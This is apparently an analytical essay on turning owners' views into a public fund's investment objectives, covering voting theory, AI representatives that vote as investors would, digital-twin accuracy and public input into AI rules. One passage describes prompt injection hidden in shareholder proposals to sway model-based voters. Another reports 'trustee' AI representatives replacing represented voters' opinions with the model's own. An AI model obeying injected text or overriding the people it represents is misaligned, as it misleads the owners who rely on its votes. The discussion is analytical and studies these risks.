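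The table contains the core of their proof. The proof requires the third statement to mean strictly "not both", so that anyone who denies it must accept the other two. Each statement has the support of two of the three groups, so a rule that treats all people alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because that means refusing both the market's return and the exclusion while insisting on both.

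List and Pettit acknowledge that the requirement to treat every statement alike is the most open to challenge. For example, whether excluding weapons makers lowers the return is largely a question of fact, and there is no obvious reason to settle it by the same vote as a question about values.

Norway's parliament came close to providing a real example when it called its oil fund's financial and ethical objectives "equally important", but it did not vote on whether the two conflict.

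### The owner in the middle

Majority voting works much better when all the options lie on a single scale. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the option preferred by the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle, then beats every other option. Miller (2014) sets out the assumptions in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. The number of voters must be odd, and each voter must have one favourite point on the scale and like other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

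Suppose five equal groups of owners would give up 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points of yearly return for other goals. The median, 0.1, would win a majority vote against any other figure. The three groups that want 0.1 or less would vote against 0.4, for example, and the three that want 0.1 or more would vote against 0. The order of the votes therefore no longer matters.

The assumption about preferences can fail even with a single scale. Some owners may think the fund should make a serious sacrifice or none at all, and that losing 0.4 points is just an expensive gesture. Suppose one owner ranks the losses 0, 0.4, 1.0 from best to worst, a second ranks them 0.4, 1.0, 0, and a third, who holds this view, ranks them 1.0, 0, 0.4. In majority votes between pairs, 0 then beats 0.4, 0.4 beats 1.0, and 1.0 beats 0.

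List (2002) also proved a version of Black's result for yes-or-no statements, in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. The discursive dilemma disappears if people can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle. No such line exists for the optimists, savers and objectors, because whichever group stands in the middle rejects a statement that the other two accept.

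### Two goals at once

With several goals, there is usually no owner in the middle. Suppose a fund must decide what percentages of its money to put into clean energy and social housing. Cautious owners want 10 per cent in each. Environmentalists want 22 in clean energy and 10 in housing, and housing campaigners want the reverse. The three groups are equal in size, and each votes for whichever portfolio is closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph with the two percentages as its axes. The table gives these distances, so each group prefers the portfolio with the smaller number.

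| Clean energy, housing | Cautious owners | Environmentalists | Housing campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, 14% | 5.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 17%, 17% | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 17%, 4% | 9.2 | 7.8 | 19.3 |
| 4%, 4% | 8.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Each portfolio beats the one above it by two groups to one. After three votes the fund has 4 per cent in each goal, although every owner wanted at least 10. All three groups are worse off than when they started.

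This instability is typical. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable majority choice requires a very unusual balance of opinion. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the condition to very large electorates. For a choice to be stable, the number of owners who want to move the portfolio in any direction must equal the number who want to move it in the opposite direction. Few real populations would balance so exactly. Earlier theorems had left open only the case of two goals and an even number of voters, and Tovey proved that in this case the probability of instability rapidly approaches 1 as the population grows.

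Without that balance, a series of majority votes can generally connect almost any two points on such a map, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. He assumed only that a small change in policy makes a small difference to how people feel about it, and that no two people have identical preferences over any small region. As McKelvey noted, somebody who controls the agenda can therefore reach almost any result, even one that is worse for everybody. An official who writes a ballot on a single amount has to stay fairly close to what the middle voter wants, but that limit disappears when there are two or more amounts and a series of votes.

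Scholars dispute how much this matters in practice. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, described some colleagues who thought such results ruled out a science of politics and others who were much less worried. My three-vote example assumes that owners never look ahead. Environmentalists who foresaw the last vote would have voted against the change to 17 per cent in each goal. Reaching an extreme result may also take a long and contrived series of proposals, while ordinary procedures tend to end near the centre.

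One remedy is to vote on each goal separately, a rule that *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle 1979) analyses. The median is 10 per cent for clean energy and 10 per cent for housing, and neither figure can lose a vote on that goal alone. The rule has to forbid proposals that change both at once, because environmentalists and housing campaigners would together prefer 16 per cent in each. Separate votes can also lead the fund to give up no return when every owner would give up some. If a third of owners would give up 0.3 points of return for climate alone, a third for housing alone and a third for health alone, the median for each goal is zero.

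Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that under certain conditions no proposal can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average of everyone's ideal points. Roughly, the conditions are that opinions spread out smoothly from one centre. The three groups above do not meet these conditions, since two thirds of owners voted to leave their average of 14 per cent in each goal. The drawback of a higher threshold, as Miller explains, is that it increases the number of positions that nobody can overturn.

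### Median or mean

Even on a single scale, the five groups' answers of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 points can be combined in different ways. The median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.3, so a $1 trillion fund would give up $1 billion a year under the median and $3 billion under the mean. A plurality rule like the one in the Dutch pension fund's ballot would choose 0, the most common answer.

The median does not depend on how far the other owners' answers are from it. If the most generous group wanted to give up 5 points instead of 1, the median would still be 0.1, while the mean would rise to 1.1. Whether that is a fault depends on what the answers represent. If they are carefully considered limits, the median loses information about people who care a great deal. If they resemble the experimental results, where the amount depended heavily on what researchers showed on the screen, a rule that a few very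 large figures cannot move is safer.

The two rules also differ in whether a group can gain by answering dishonestly. Under the median, the group that wants 1.0 gains nothing by claiming 5.0, because the median would not change. The group could change it only by answering below 0.1, which would move it further from 1.0. Under the mean, the same group could claim 4.5 and bring the average to exactly 1.0.

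The other groups would respond. If the form accepts answers from 0 to 1, the group that wants 1.0 is already at the maximum, and the groups that want 0 or 0.1 answer 0. The group that wants 0.4 answers 1, which brings the mean to the 0.4 it wants. If the form accepted answers up to 5, the most generous group would answer 5, everyone else would answer 0, and the mean would be 1.0. The form's upper limit would therefore determine whether the fund gave up $4 billion or $10 billion a year. A single owner among millions has almost nothing to gain from exaggerating, so many would probably answer honestly. Campaigns are the bigger risk, because they can tell all their supporters to write down the maximum.

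Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules for choosing a point on a single scale that ask each person only for their favourite point, treat everyone equally, and never choose a point when everyone prefers the same alternative. He showed that, among these, honesty is always each person's best policy under exactly those rules that take the median, possibly after adding some fixed ballots that belong to no voter and are fewer than the voters. The theorem requires single-peaked preferences, and Moulin left the extension to two dimensions as a difficult problem.

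A legislature can state its own caution openly by adding fixed ballots. Two ballots at 0, for example, change the median of the five groups' answers from 0.1 to 0. Evenly spaced fixed ballots instead produce a compromise. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this version to proportionality. If each owner wants a budget to go entirely to one of two goals, the method divides the money in proportion to the number of owners on each side.

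Suppose three groups want a whole budget to go to clean energy and two want it all to go to housing. The ordinary median gives clean energy everything. If we add fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the nine ballots for clean energy's share are 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100. Clean energy receives the middle value, 60 per cent, as it would under the mean, but nobody can improve their result by exaggerating.

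| Rule applied to the five groups' answers | Yearly loss (points) | Cost on $1 trillion | Does exaggeration pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0 | $0 | Not exaggeration, but tactical voting can |
| Median | 0.1 | $1 billion | No |
| Mean, honest answers | 0.3 | $3 billion | Yes |
| Mean, tactical answers from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | $4 billion | Yes |
| Median with fixed ballots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.4 | $4 billion | No |

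### Strong feelings and minorities

When the median answer sets the target, a minority that feels strongly about one issue can lose every time. Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel without encouraging everyone to claim the maximum. Each person receives the same number of credits to spend across several questions, and casting v votes on a question uses v² credits, so two votes use 4 credits and five use 25. Each further vote uses more credits than the last, so somebody who cares twice as much about a question has reason to cast about twice as many votes.

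Suppose three owners mildly oppose excluding weapons makers and two strongly support it. With one vote each, the exclusion fails three to two. If instead each opponent spends 4 credits on 2 votes and each supporter spends 25 credits on 5 votes, the exclusion passes by 10 votes to 6.

Credits measure strength of preference only if people would like to keep some for other questions. On a ballot with a single question, everyone might as well spend all their credits. People can also gain by working together. One owner with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but four friends who spend 25 credits each can buy 20 between them. A national register would stop people from inventing extra voters, but it would not stop a campaign from persuading supporters to trade credits.

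A fund could also divide the portfolio instead of setting a single target. Each of the five groups would control $200 billion of the $1 trillion and run it at the loss it accepts. Two groups would give up nothing, and the other three would give up $0.2 billion, $0.8 billion and $2 billion a year. The total is $3 billion, the same as under the mean, but no majority can outvote a minority because each group decides only for its own part. The manager also receives a consistent instruction for each part, which avoids a contradictory instruction for the whole fund.

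This works cleanly only if each group also keeps its own returns. If the returns go into a common state budget, the most generous group pays only a fifth of the cost of its choice, so it has a reason to choose a larger loss than it would accept if it paid the full cost. Some goals are also hard to divide. An owner who thinks the nation should have no part in making nuclear weapons is unlikely to be satisfied if 80 per cent of the fund still invests in them. A divided fund would also have less influence at company meetings, as a fund with pass-through voting does.

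### Whether discussion puts people on one scale

If single-peaked preferences keep majority votes from cycling, discussion might help by leading people to see an issue in the same terms, even if they don't agree on an answer. In a debate on electricity, for example, people might come to place coal, gas and wind on a scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, and disagree only about which point on it is best.

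List and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. In each, organisers surveyed a random sample of people, brought them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts, and surveyed them again. Participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns around New Haven, Connecticut. For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of options along which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences, and recorded that share.

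The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest rise was on tax revenue in New Haven, from 52 to 80 per cent. The rise averaged 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 12 on three that had received somewhat more. The share did not rise on the three most prominent issues. It rose by an average of 15 points among people who knew more at the end and 5 among those who knew less, which suggests that learning played a part.

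By the researchers' measure, agreement on the best option fell slightly on average. Most of the polls had no control group. In New Haven, however, the two halves of the sample discussed the topics in different orders, and the change on tax sharing came mainly around the time each half discussed it.

The evidence is encouraging for a public fund, but indirect. None of the issues concerned investment, and a fund's ethics can be very prominent, as Norway found in 2025. All 13 issues already had a majority winner before the discussion, so the weekends made cycles less likely but did not remove any. The winner changed on eight of the issues. Consulting a fund's owners before discussion could therefore give a different answer from consulting them afterwards, even if both answers were consistent.

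Agreeing on one scale may also leave people out. If an assembly comes to see responsible investment as a choice about how much return to give up for the climate, a member who cares mainly about weapons cannot express that concern on the scale. The Texas participants found it harder to agree on a scale for electricity goals than for electricity policies. Before the discussion, on average only 31 per cent had rankings that fitted a common order of goals such as low cost, a clean environment and jobs, and afterwards 42 per cent did. A fund's objective looks much more like a list of such goals than like a choice between power stations.

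### What a legislature or board can add

A legislature can leave questions of fact off the ballot. In the weapons example, it could ask an independent body to estimate what the exclusion would cost, and ask owners only how much they would pay for it. That would remove the contradiction between the three majorities, although owners who distrusted the estimate might answer as if it were wrong.

The fund can also decide in advance which answers take priority. List and Pettit describe this as settling some statements by vote and letting those results determine the rest. The choice of priorities affects what the fund does. If return and the existence of a conflict take priority, the fund keeps its weapons makers. If the exclusion and the conflict take priority, it sells them and accepts a lower return. If return and the exclusion take priority, it must officially deny a conflict that most owners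 believe exists.

Taking a majority vote on each reason can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they can afford it. But no worker accepts all three points, so all three oppose the purchase. A board that followed the majority on each point would buy the device.

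A high threshold can also prevent contradictions. If owners vote on k statements and the fund adopts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of them, the adopted set must be consistent. With three statements, less than a third of owners oppose each adopted one, so at least one owner must accept all three. Since that owner's views are consistent, so are the statements. The same guarantee for the 19 proposals that Norway's Future Panel adopted would have required nearly 95 per cent support for each, instead of more than 75. But such a threshold leaves most questions unanswered. In the weapons example, no statement has more than two thirds support, so the manager would receive no instruction.

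The remaining option is to give somebody authority to fill the gaps. List and Pettit point out that company directors already have this role. They suggest that the power could apply only when members' answers conflict, and that members who think a board has used it badly could appeal to an independent body. Without such a power, the manager would resolve the conflict and so decide a question of values that the owners had not delegated.

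For a public fund, the legislature could turn most of the problem into questions about amounts. It could ask owners for the largest yearly loss they would accept, take the median, and then ask them how to divide that sum between two goals, using evenly spaced fixed ballots. With the figures above, the manager of a $1 trillion fund could give up $1 billion a year, with $600 million going to clean energy and $400 million to housing. The estimated cost of any exclusion would come out of the same $1 billion. One weakness is that an owner who would pay for clean energy but not for housing cannot sensibly name a total before knowing the division. The legislature could repeat the vote on the total after publishing the division, but it would have to say in advance when the voting would stop.

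## AI representatives that vote as each owner would

Every rule for combining owners' answers depends on owners answering, but most people who are offered a say over a large fund never use it. At Vanguard, about one eligible investor in fifty takes part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could receive each investor's views and vote as that person would. The paper presents these AI representatives as a complement to the investor assemblies, which its co-author Hélène Landemore helped design. It also sets out a research agenda but does not test the proposed system.

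### From one person's views to a fund's vote

The fund would first ask each investor about their background and policy views. Some questions would be open-ended so that people could explain their reasons. The fund would ask again from time to time and before contentious meetings.

When a proposal comes up at a company, an AI model would read it along with one investor's views and estimate the probability that the investor would support it. The fund could use the same model for everyone and change only the views it provides. Or it could fine-tune the model by training it further on people's past decisions. Fine-tuning may improve the predictions, but a model fine-tuned only on environmental votes might predict votes on executive pay poorly.

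The fund then weights each probability by the investor's holding and adds up the results:

support for proposal k = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

- vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund: the amount they have invested, sᵢ, divided by everyone's investments together.
- πᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that investor i supports proposal k, given the investor's views, xᵢ, and the text of the proposal, pₖ.

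Suppose a fund has three investors.

| Investor | Holding | vᵢ | πᵢ | vᵢ × πᵢ | vᵢ × πᵢ, with πᵢ rounded to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Second | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Third | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | – | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The fund could cast 59 per cent of its votes for the proposal and 41 per cent against, or follow the majority and cast them all in favour. The paper also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. Support then falls to 40 per cent, so a fund that follows the majority would vote against. If the three owners had equal weights, as in a public fund, support would be 70 per cent without rounding and 67 per cent with it.

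Rounding each person's predicted probability to a yes or no gives the best guess about that person but can badly distort the total. If a million investors each had a 40 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, about 400,000 would vote for it, but after rounding the fund would count none. Adding up the unrounded probabilities gives a better total, provided they are accurate on average, so that, for example, 40 per cent of the people the model rates at 0.4 would vote yes.

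An AI representative could make finer distinctions than a menu of voting policies allows. Fulay and colleagues imagine an investor who generally supports climate measures but makes an exception for the industry they work in. No ready-made policy would suit this person.

### How well models predict one person

A digital twin is a model given a real person's data in order to predict that person's answers. Much of the optimism about digital twins comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2026 with a much newer model). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a model each person's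 data, except the answers it had to predict, and counted how often its answers matched the person's.

| Source of the prediction | Matching answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
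| Model given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model given both and trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Researchers often quote the last column, which allows for people contradicting themselves. In the 2024 version, the figure for models given interviews was 85 per cent, but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and the person's own consistency a model closes. Models given both the interview and the survey close about two thirds of that gap, while models given only demographics close about a twentieth.

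Two-hour interviews did not help the model predict choices about money. In games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey data and 0.27 with demographics alone. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choice that earned the most. An AI representative might therefore understate how much its owner would give up for other people, which a fund needs to know to set an exchange rate.

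Models do worse on questions unlike those in the person's data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and compares them with AI models of them, called digital twins, on 164 outcomes. The accuracy score falls with distance from the person's answer, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins scored 0.748, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

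The 500 answers did help to rank people, for example by how much they trust a company. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the model without personal data, though the twins' correlation was lower on political questions. The researchers' best result was 0.23, which they got by reducing the randomness in the answers of the same model, GPT-4.1. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Park and colleagues used a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, so part of the difference between the two studies may be due to progress in the models. But their survey questions were also much more similar to the material they gave the model. A shareholder proposal about a company's bylaws is more like the unfamiliar questions that Peng and colleagues asked.

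*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from personal information when 2026 models predicted individuals' later answers to a Dutch national survey panel. GPT-5.4 matched 48 per cent of answers exactly without personal information and 53 per cent with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Selecting the right evidence helps somewhat. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model's exact accuracy rose from about 57 to 62 per cent when it received a learned selection of a person's relevant answers instead of the full record.

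### Averages and groups

A fund that needs only the vote total could tolerate errors about individual owners if they cancelled out, but in the study by Peng and colleagues they often did not. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was significant on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were therefore about as accurate as the average answer of eight to ten randomly chosen people. They were also more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for universal healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm, so AI representatives might be too accepting of hiring software when voting on a shareholder proposal about it.

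Models seem more useful when they supplement real answers. The Dutch models came much closer to the overall spread of people's answers once they had personal data, particularly on politics and values. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between policies two at a time, from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Adding a model's predictions to the answers of a random sample of these volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. A public fund could likewise survey a few thousand citizens drawn by lot and use a model to predict their answers to the remaining questions.

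There seems to be no published trial that compares AI representatives' votes with shareholders' own, so the Brazilian data are also the closest available substitute. The models predicted individuals' choices better than a rule that assumes left-wing people always choose the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing people the right-wing candidate's. That rule works much like a voting policy chosen from a menu, so the result is some evidence that representatives could improve on menus. But the volunteers chose among policies already discussed in a presidential campaign, whereas shareholders have rarely heard of the proposals they vote on.

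Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues found that AI twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In a public fund, less accurate representatives for poorer citizens would undo part of the equality that comes from giving everyone the same share. Jia and colleagues found no large gaps by gender, age or household stage, but they did not compare income groups in that test. Their models were least accurate for people whose answers followed rare patterns, and those people would lose most if a representative nudged them towards the typical view.

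Representatives alone would not solve the problem of low participation, either. Someone who will not spend five minutes picking a voting policy is unlikely to do a two-hour interview. The fund would have only demographics for that person, and a representative built on those predicts answers hardly better than assuming everyone would give the most common one. The fund could look for other data on what citizens think, but few people would want a state fund to keep records of their political opinions.

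### Whose values the existing tools apply

Investment firms already use AI in proxy voting, but they use it to carry out their own judgement. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis with an in-house platform called Proxy IQ. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the platform manages votes at American companies, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

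Romanek notes in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* that the bank had earlier decided to take its recommendations from its own stewardship team. Nothing in these accounts suggests that clients' personal views enter the system. Proxy IQ therefore replaces a proxy adviser's view of good corporate governance with JPMorgan's. This may suit clients who trust the bank, but it does not identify what clients want.

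The director of investment management at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has encouraged firms to go further. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the director described an AI agent that would check hundreds of company ballots against "your expressed values" at almost no cost. The audience was investment advisers, so the values would be the advisers' own. The director was giving only personal views and said that people would have to review the agent's output.

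SEC guidance issued in December 2026 gave investors more room to express their values. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the guidance describes pass-through voting as letting investors state their own preferences as well as choose from a menu. More than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400. Lawyers would have to settle whether a model's estimate of an investor's preference counts as the investor stating one.

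### Predicting a vote and predicting a considered preference

Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually predict how an investor would vote with "significantly more time, knowledge, and resources", which is a different task from predicting how the investor would vote today. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who does what constituents ask, and a trustee, who does what seems best for them. A representative that predicts today's vote is a delegate, while one that predicts a considered preference is closer to a trustee because it must sometimes vote against its owner's current views.

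Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles, using four models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, in one version, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote in each of six five-year periods, from 0 to 100. The researchers then added up the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

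Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total.

Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no vote scores 60 and then 50. If α is 1, yes wins by 340 to 310. If α is 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 98. The person and the proposal are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides the vote. For a fund meant to serve future generations, α would be a large part of the objective.

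On issues where experts disagree, the trustees moved towards the opinion the model gave when it represented no voter. Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent among delegates to 92 per cent among trustees that gave the long term more weight. Representatives of Republican voters agreed with the model's own opinion on 19 per cent of contested votes as delegates and 62 per cent as trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. On issues where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the expert view. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among trustees.

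The results fit two explanations. Republicans might adopt these positions if they had time to study them, or the model might have replaced their opinions with its own. Researchers cannot check which is right by asking the voters, because the voters were invented. The limited evidence from real people favours the second explanation. In the Dutch pension panel, three days of study barely changed the balance of opinion among members who had a view. That was one small panel on one subject, and newer models may also drift less.

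An owner assembly could test how well a model predicts people's views after deliberation. A fund could give the model each member's answers from the first morning, ask it to predict their answers after the last session, and compare its predictions with what they actually answered. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether models can reproduce the result of a discussion between people. They suggest that the AI could show investors the choice it thinks they would make after reflection and let them accept or reject it. That would keep the decision with the owner, but it would also take up the time that the representative was supposed to save.

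### Disengagement

People who hand their votes to software may stop thinking about the questions and eventually lose the ability to judge the answers. Fulay and colleagues take this risk seriously, but they reply that small investors hardly take part now, so a representative would give them influence they don't have. It could also draw them in by explaining surprising votes and pointing out the few proposals that touch on their strongest values.

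The first half of the reply is persuasive for someone who owns an index fund and has never voted. It is weaker for a public fund, because citizens already argue about what the fund should do and vote for the politicians who control it. A minister who could cite a million simulated votes for a policy might have less reason to listen to citizens themselves. The second half is a prediction about behaviour that only a trial could confirm.

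One safeguard is to have the representative vote only when it is confident. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with digital twins of survey workers, which answered a question only if the model's reported confidence was above 75 per cent. The remaining 48.9 per cent of questions went back to the person. On a seven-point scale, the twins' average error was 0.97 on the confident answers and 1.22 on all answers, a modest gain for so much extra work. At that rate, a fund that voted on ten items at each of 3,000 meetings would send every owner nearly 15,000 questions. It would have to return only the most important votes, and someone would have to decide which those are.

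### Who answers for a wrong vote

If the 72.8 per cent accuracy on survey questions carried over to company ballots, an owner who checked 100 votes would disagree with about 27 of them. The same owner would change their own mind on about 20 if they voted again two weeks later, so many of the disagreements would not be model errors. It would be difficult to tell which ones were, and the company would not repeat its meeting to correct them.

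Fulay and colleagues want each owner to receive the representative's vote and reasons as it votes, and to be able to correct it for future votes. They also favour systems whose criteria outsiders can inspect and contest. They concede that the law on who is responsible is unsettled, though existing American rules suggest it is the investment firm. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* requires a firm that votes for clients to reasonably understand their objectives, and says it should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong information. A firm that used representatives would presumably have to show that it had tested their predictions. A public fund would need an equivalent rule that named the board or minister responsible.

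The greater danger is an error that millions of representatives share. Every representative would read the same proposal, and the interested party who writes it could hide wording that changes what a model does with the text, a technique called prompt injection. Fulay and colleagues call language models "incorruptible", in contrast to an assembly whose members a company might bribe. But a trick that works on one representative would probably work on most of those that run on the same model, whereas bribing one member of a 150-person assembly changes only one vote. In a thesis that also tests defences, Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British experiment to simulate prompt injection attacks on AI systems that combine people's opinions into a joint statement, and found that the attacks' success depended on the balance of opinion and the style of argument.

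### What votes on proposals leave undecided

Even perfect representatives could vote only on the questions on company ballots, which the owners do not choose. Almazora reports that shareholders in the United States submitted 951 proposals in 2025 and 789 in 2026. If nobody files a proposal on a subject, the owners' views on it never reach a vote.

These ballots leave most of a fund's objective undecided. If owners vote to make an oil company publish its emissions, the manager still doesn't know whether to hold more or less of that company, how much risk to take, or which industries to avoid. Majority votes on separate proposals can also contradict one another.

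In principle, a manager could work out an exchange rate from a long series of votes. If representatives supported emission cuts that cost up to $60 a tonne and rejected more expensive ones, the owners' price would be about $60. But few proposals state a cost per tonne, and the votes would be a model's predictions about trade-offs with money, which models have predicted worst. The price that the Dutch investors themselves put on a tonne of carbon depended mostly on how many tonnes were on offer, so even a representative that copied one investor perfectly would probably give a different price per tonne for each quantity.

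If a representative already had a reliable statement of how much return its owner would give up, the manager could use that statement directly instead of inferring it from votes. The fund would gain more from collecting good statements of this kind than from simulating thousands of votes on proposals that other people wrote.

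## Turning public input into an AI system's instructions

Several organisations have turned the views of many people into rules that a computer system had to follow. None of these systems managed money, but they are the nearest precedents for turning owners' wishes into instructions for an AI manager.

### A food charity's voting models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and caterers and finds volunteers to drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff choose who gets each donation. One person might place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and staff often picked whichever recipient was convenient, so 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted a fairer spread, but that could mean longer drives for its volunteers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year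 of work in which the people involved decided how to balance fairness against driving distance.

The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, the recipient organisations, the volunteers and the donors. The people who ate the food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Each participant chose which recipient should get a donation in 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients. They saw eight facts about each one, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of its last donation. The researchers picked these facts from what people had mentioned in earlier interviews. They left out addresses and the type of organisation because these might have prompted biased choices.

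A program then looked for weights that would reproduce each person's choices. It gave every recipient a score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

The x's are the facts about the recipient and the β's are the weights the person seems to put on them. Suppose one volunteer's model adds 2 points for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracts 1 point for every 10 minutes of driving. A pantry 35 minutes away in an area with 40 per cent poverty scores 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. One that is 10 minutes away, in an area with 15 per cent poverty, scores 3 − 1 = 2. The ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, meaning this volunteer would drive up to 20 minutes further to reach an area where the poverty rate is 10 percentage points higher. The Dutch pension study gives a formula of this general kind but does not estimate its weights for anyone.

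Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by hand. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched people's choices 83 per cent of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Ten people then adopted the learned model and five adopted their own rules. One of the five kept his rules because he thought policy should start from principles, although they had matched only 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model had matched 90 per cent. A staff member found that her written rules favoured poor areas while her choices between pairs favoured short drives, and she kept the model built from her choices. A fund that used only one method would miss such conflicts in a person's priorities.

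For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients and gave each one points based on its rank. The algorithm was supposed to correct the staff's habits, but the participants chose to give the staff 46 per cent of the voting power on average, compared with 24 per cent for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Three staff members shared the 46 per cent, so each of their models counted about eight times as much as a donor's.

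Participants thought the result was fair, mostly because several groups had shaped it. Nearly all liked that a human dispatcher would make the final choice from a list of twelve. Eight felt more sympathetic towards the charity after seeing how hard the decisions were. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food, and wondered whether other people had built their models with any care. The participants were a small group who had volunteered for the study and spent hours with the researchers, so their approval is weak evidence of what people who were never asked would think.

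The researchers also checked what the combined models would do, by rerunning 1,760 donations from 2018.

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one recipient taking everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

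In the simulation, donations became more equal and the drives did not get longer. The simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours, and the charity had not yet used the system for real deliveries when *WeBuildAI* was published.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, trains a language model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles, then learns from comparisons in which an AI system picks the better of two answers according to one of the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports the results.

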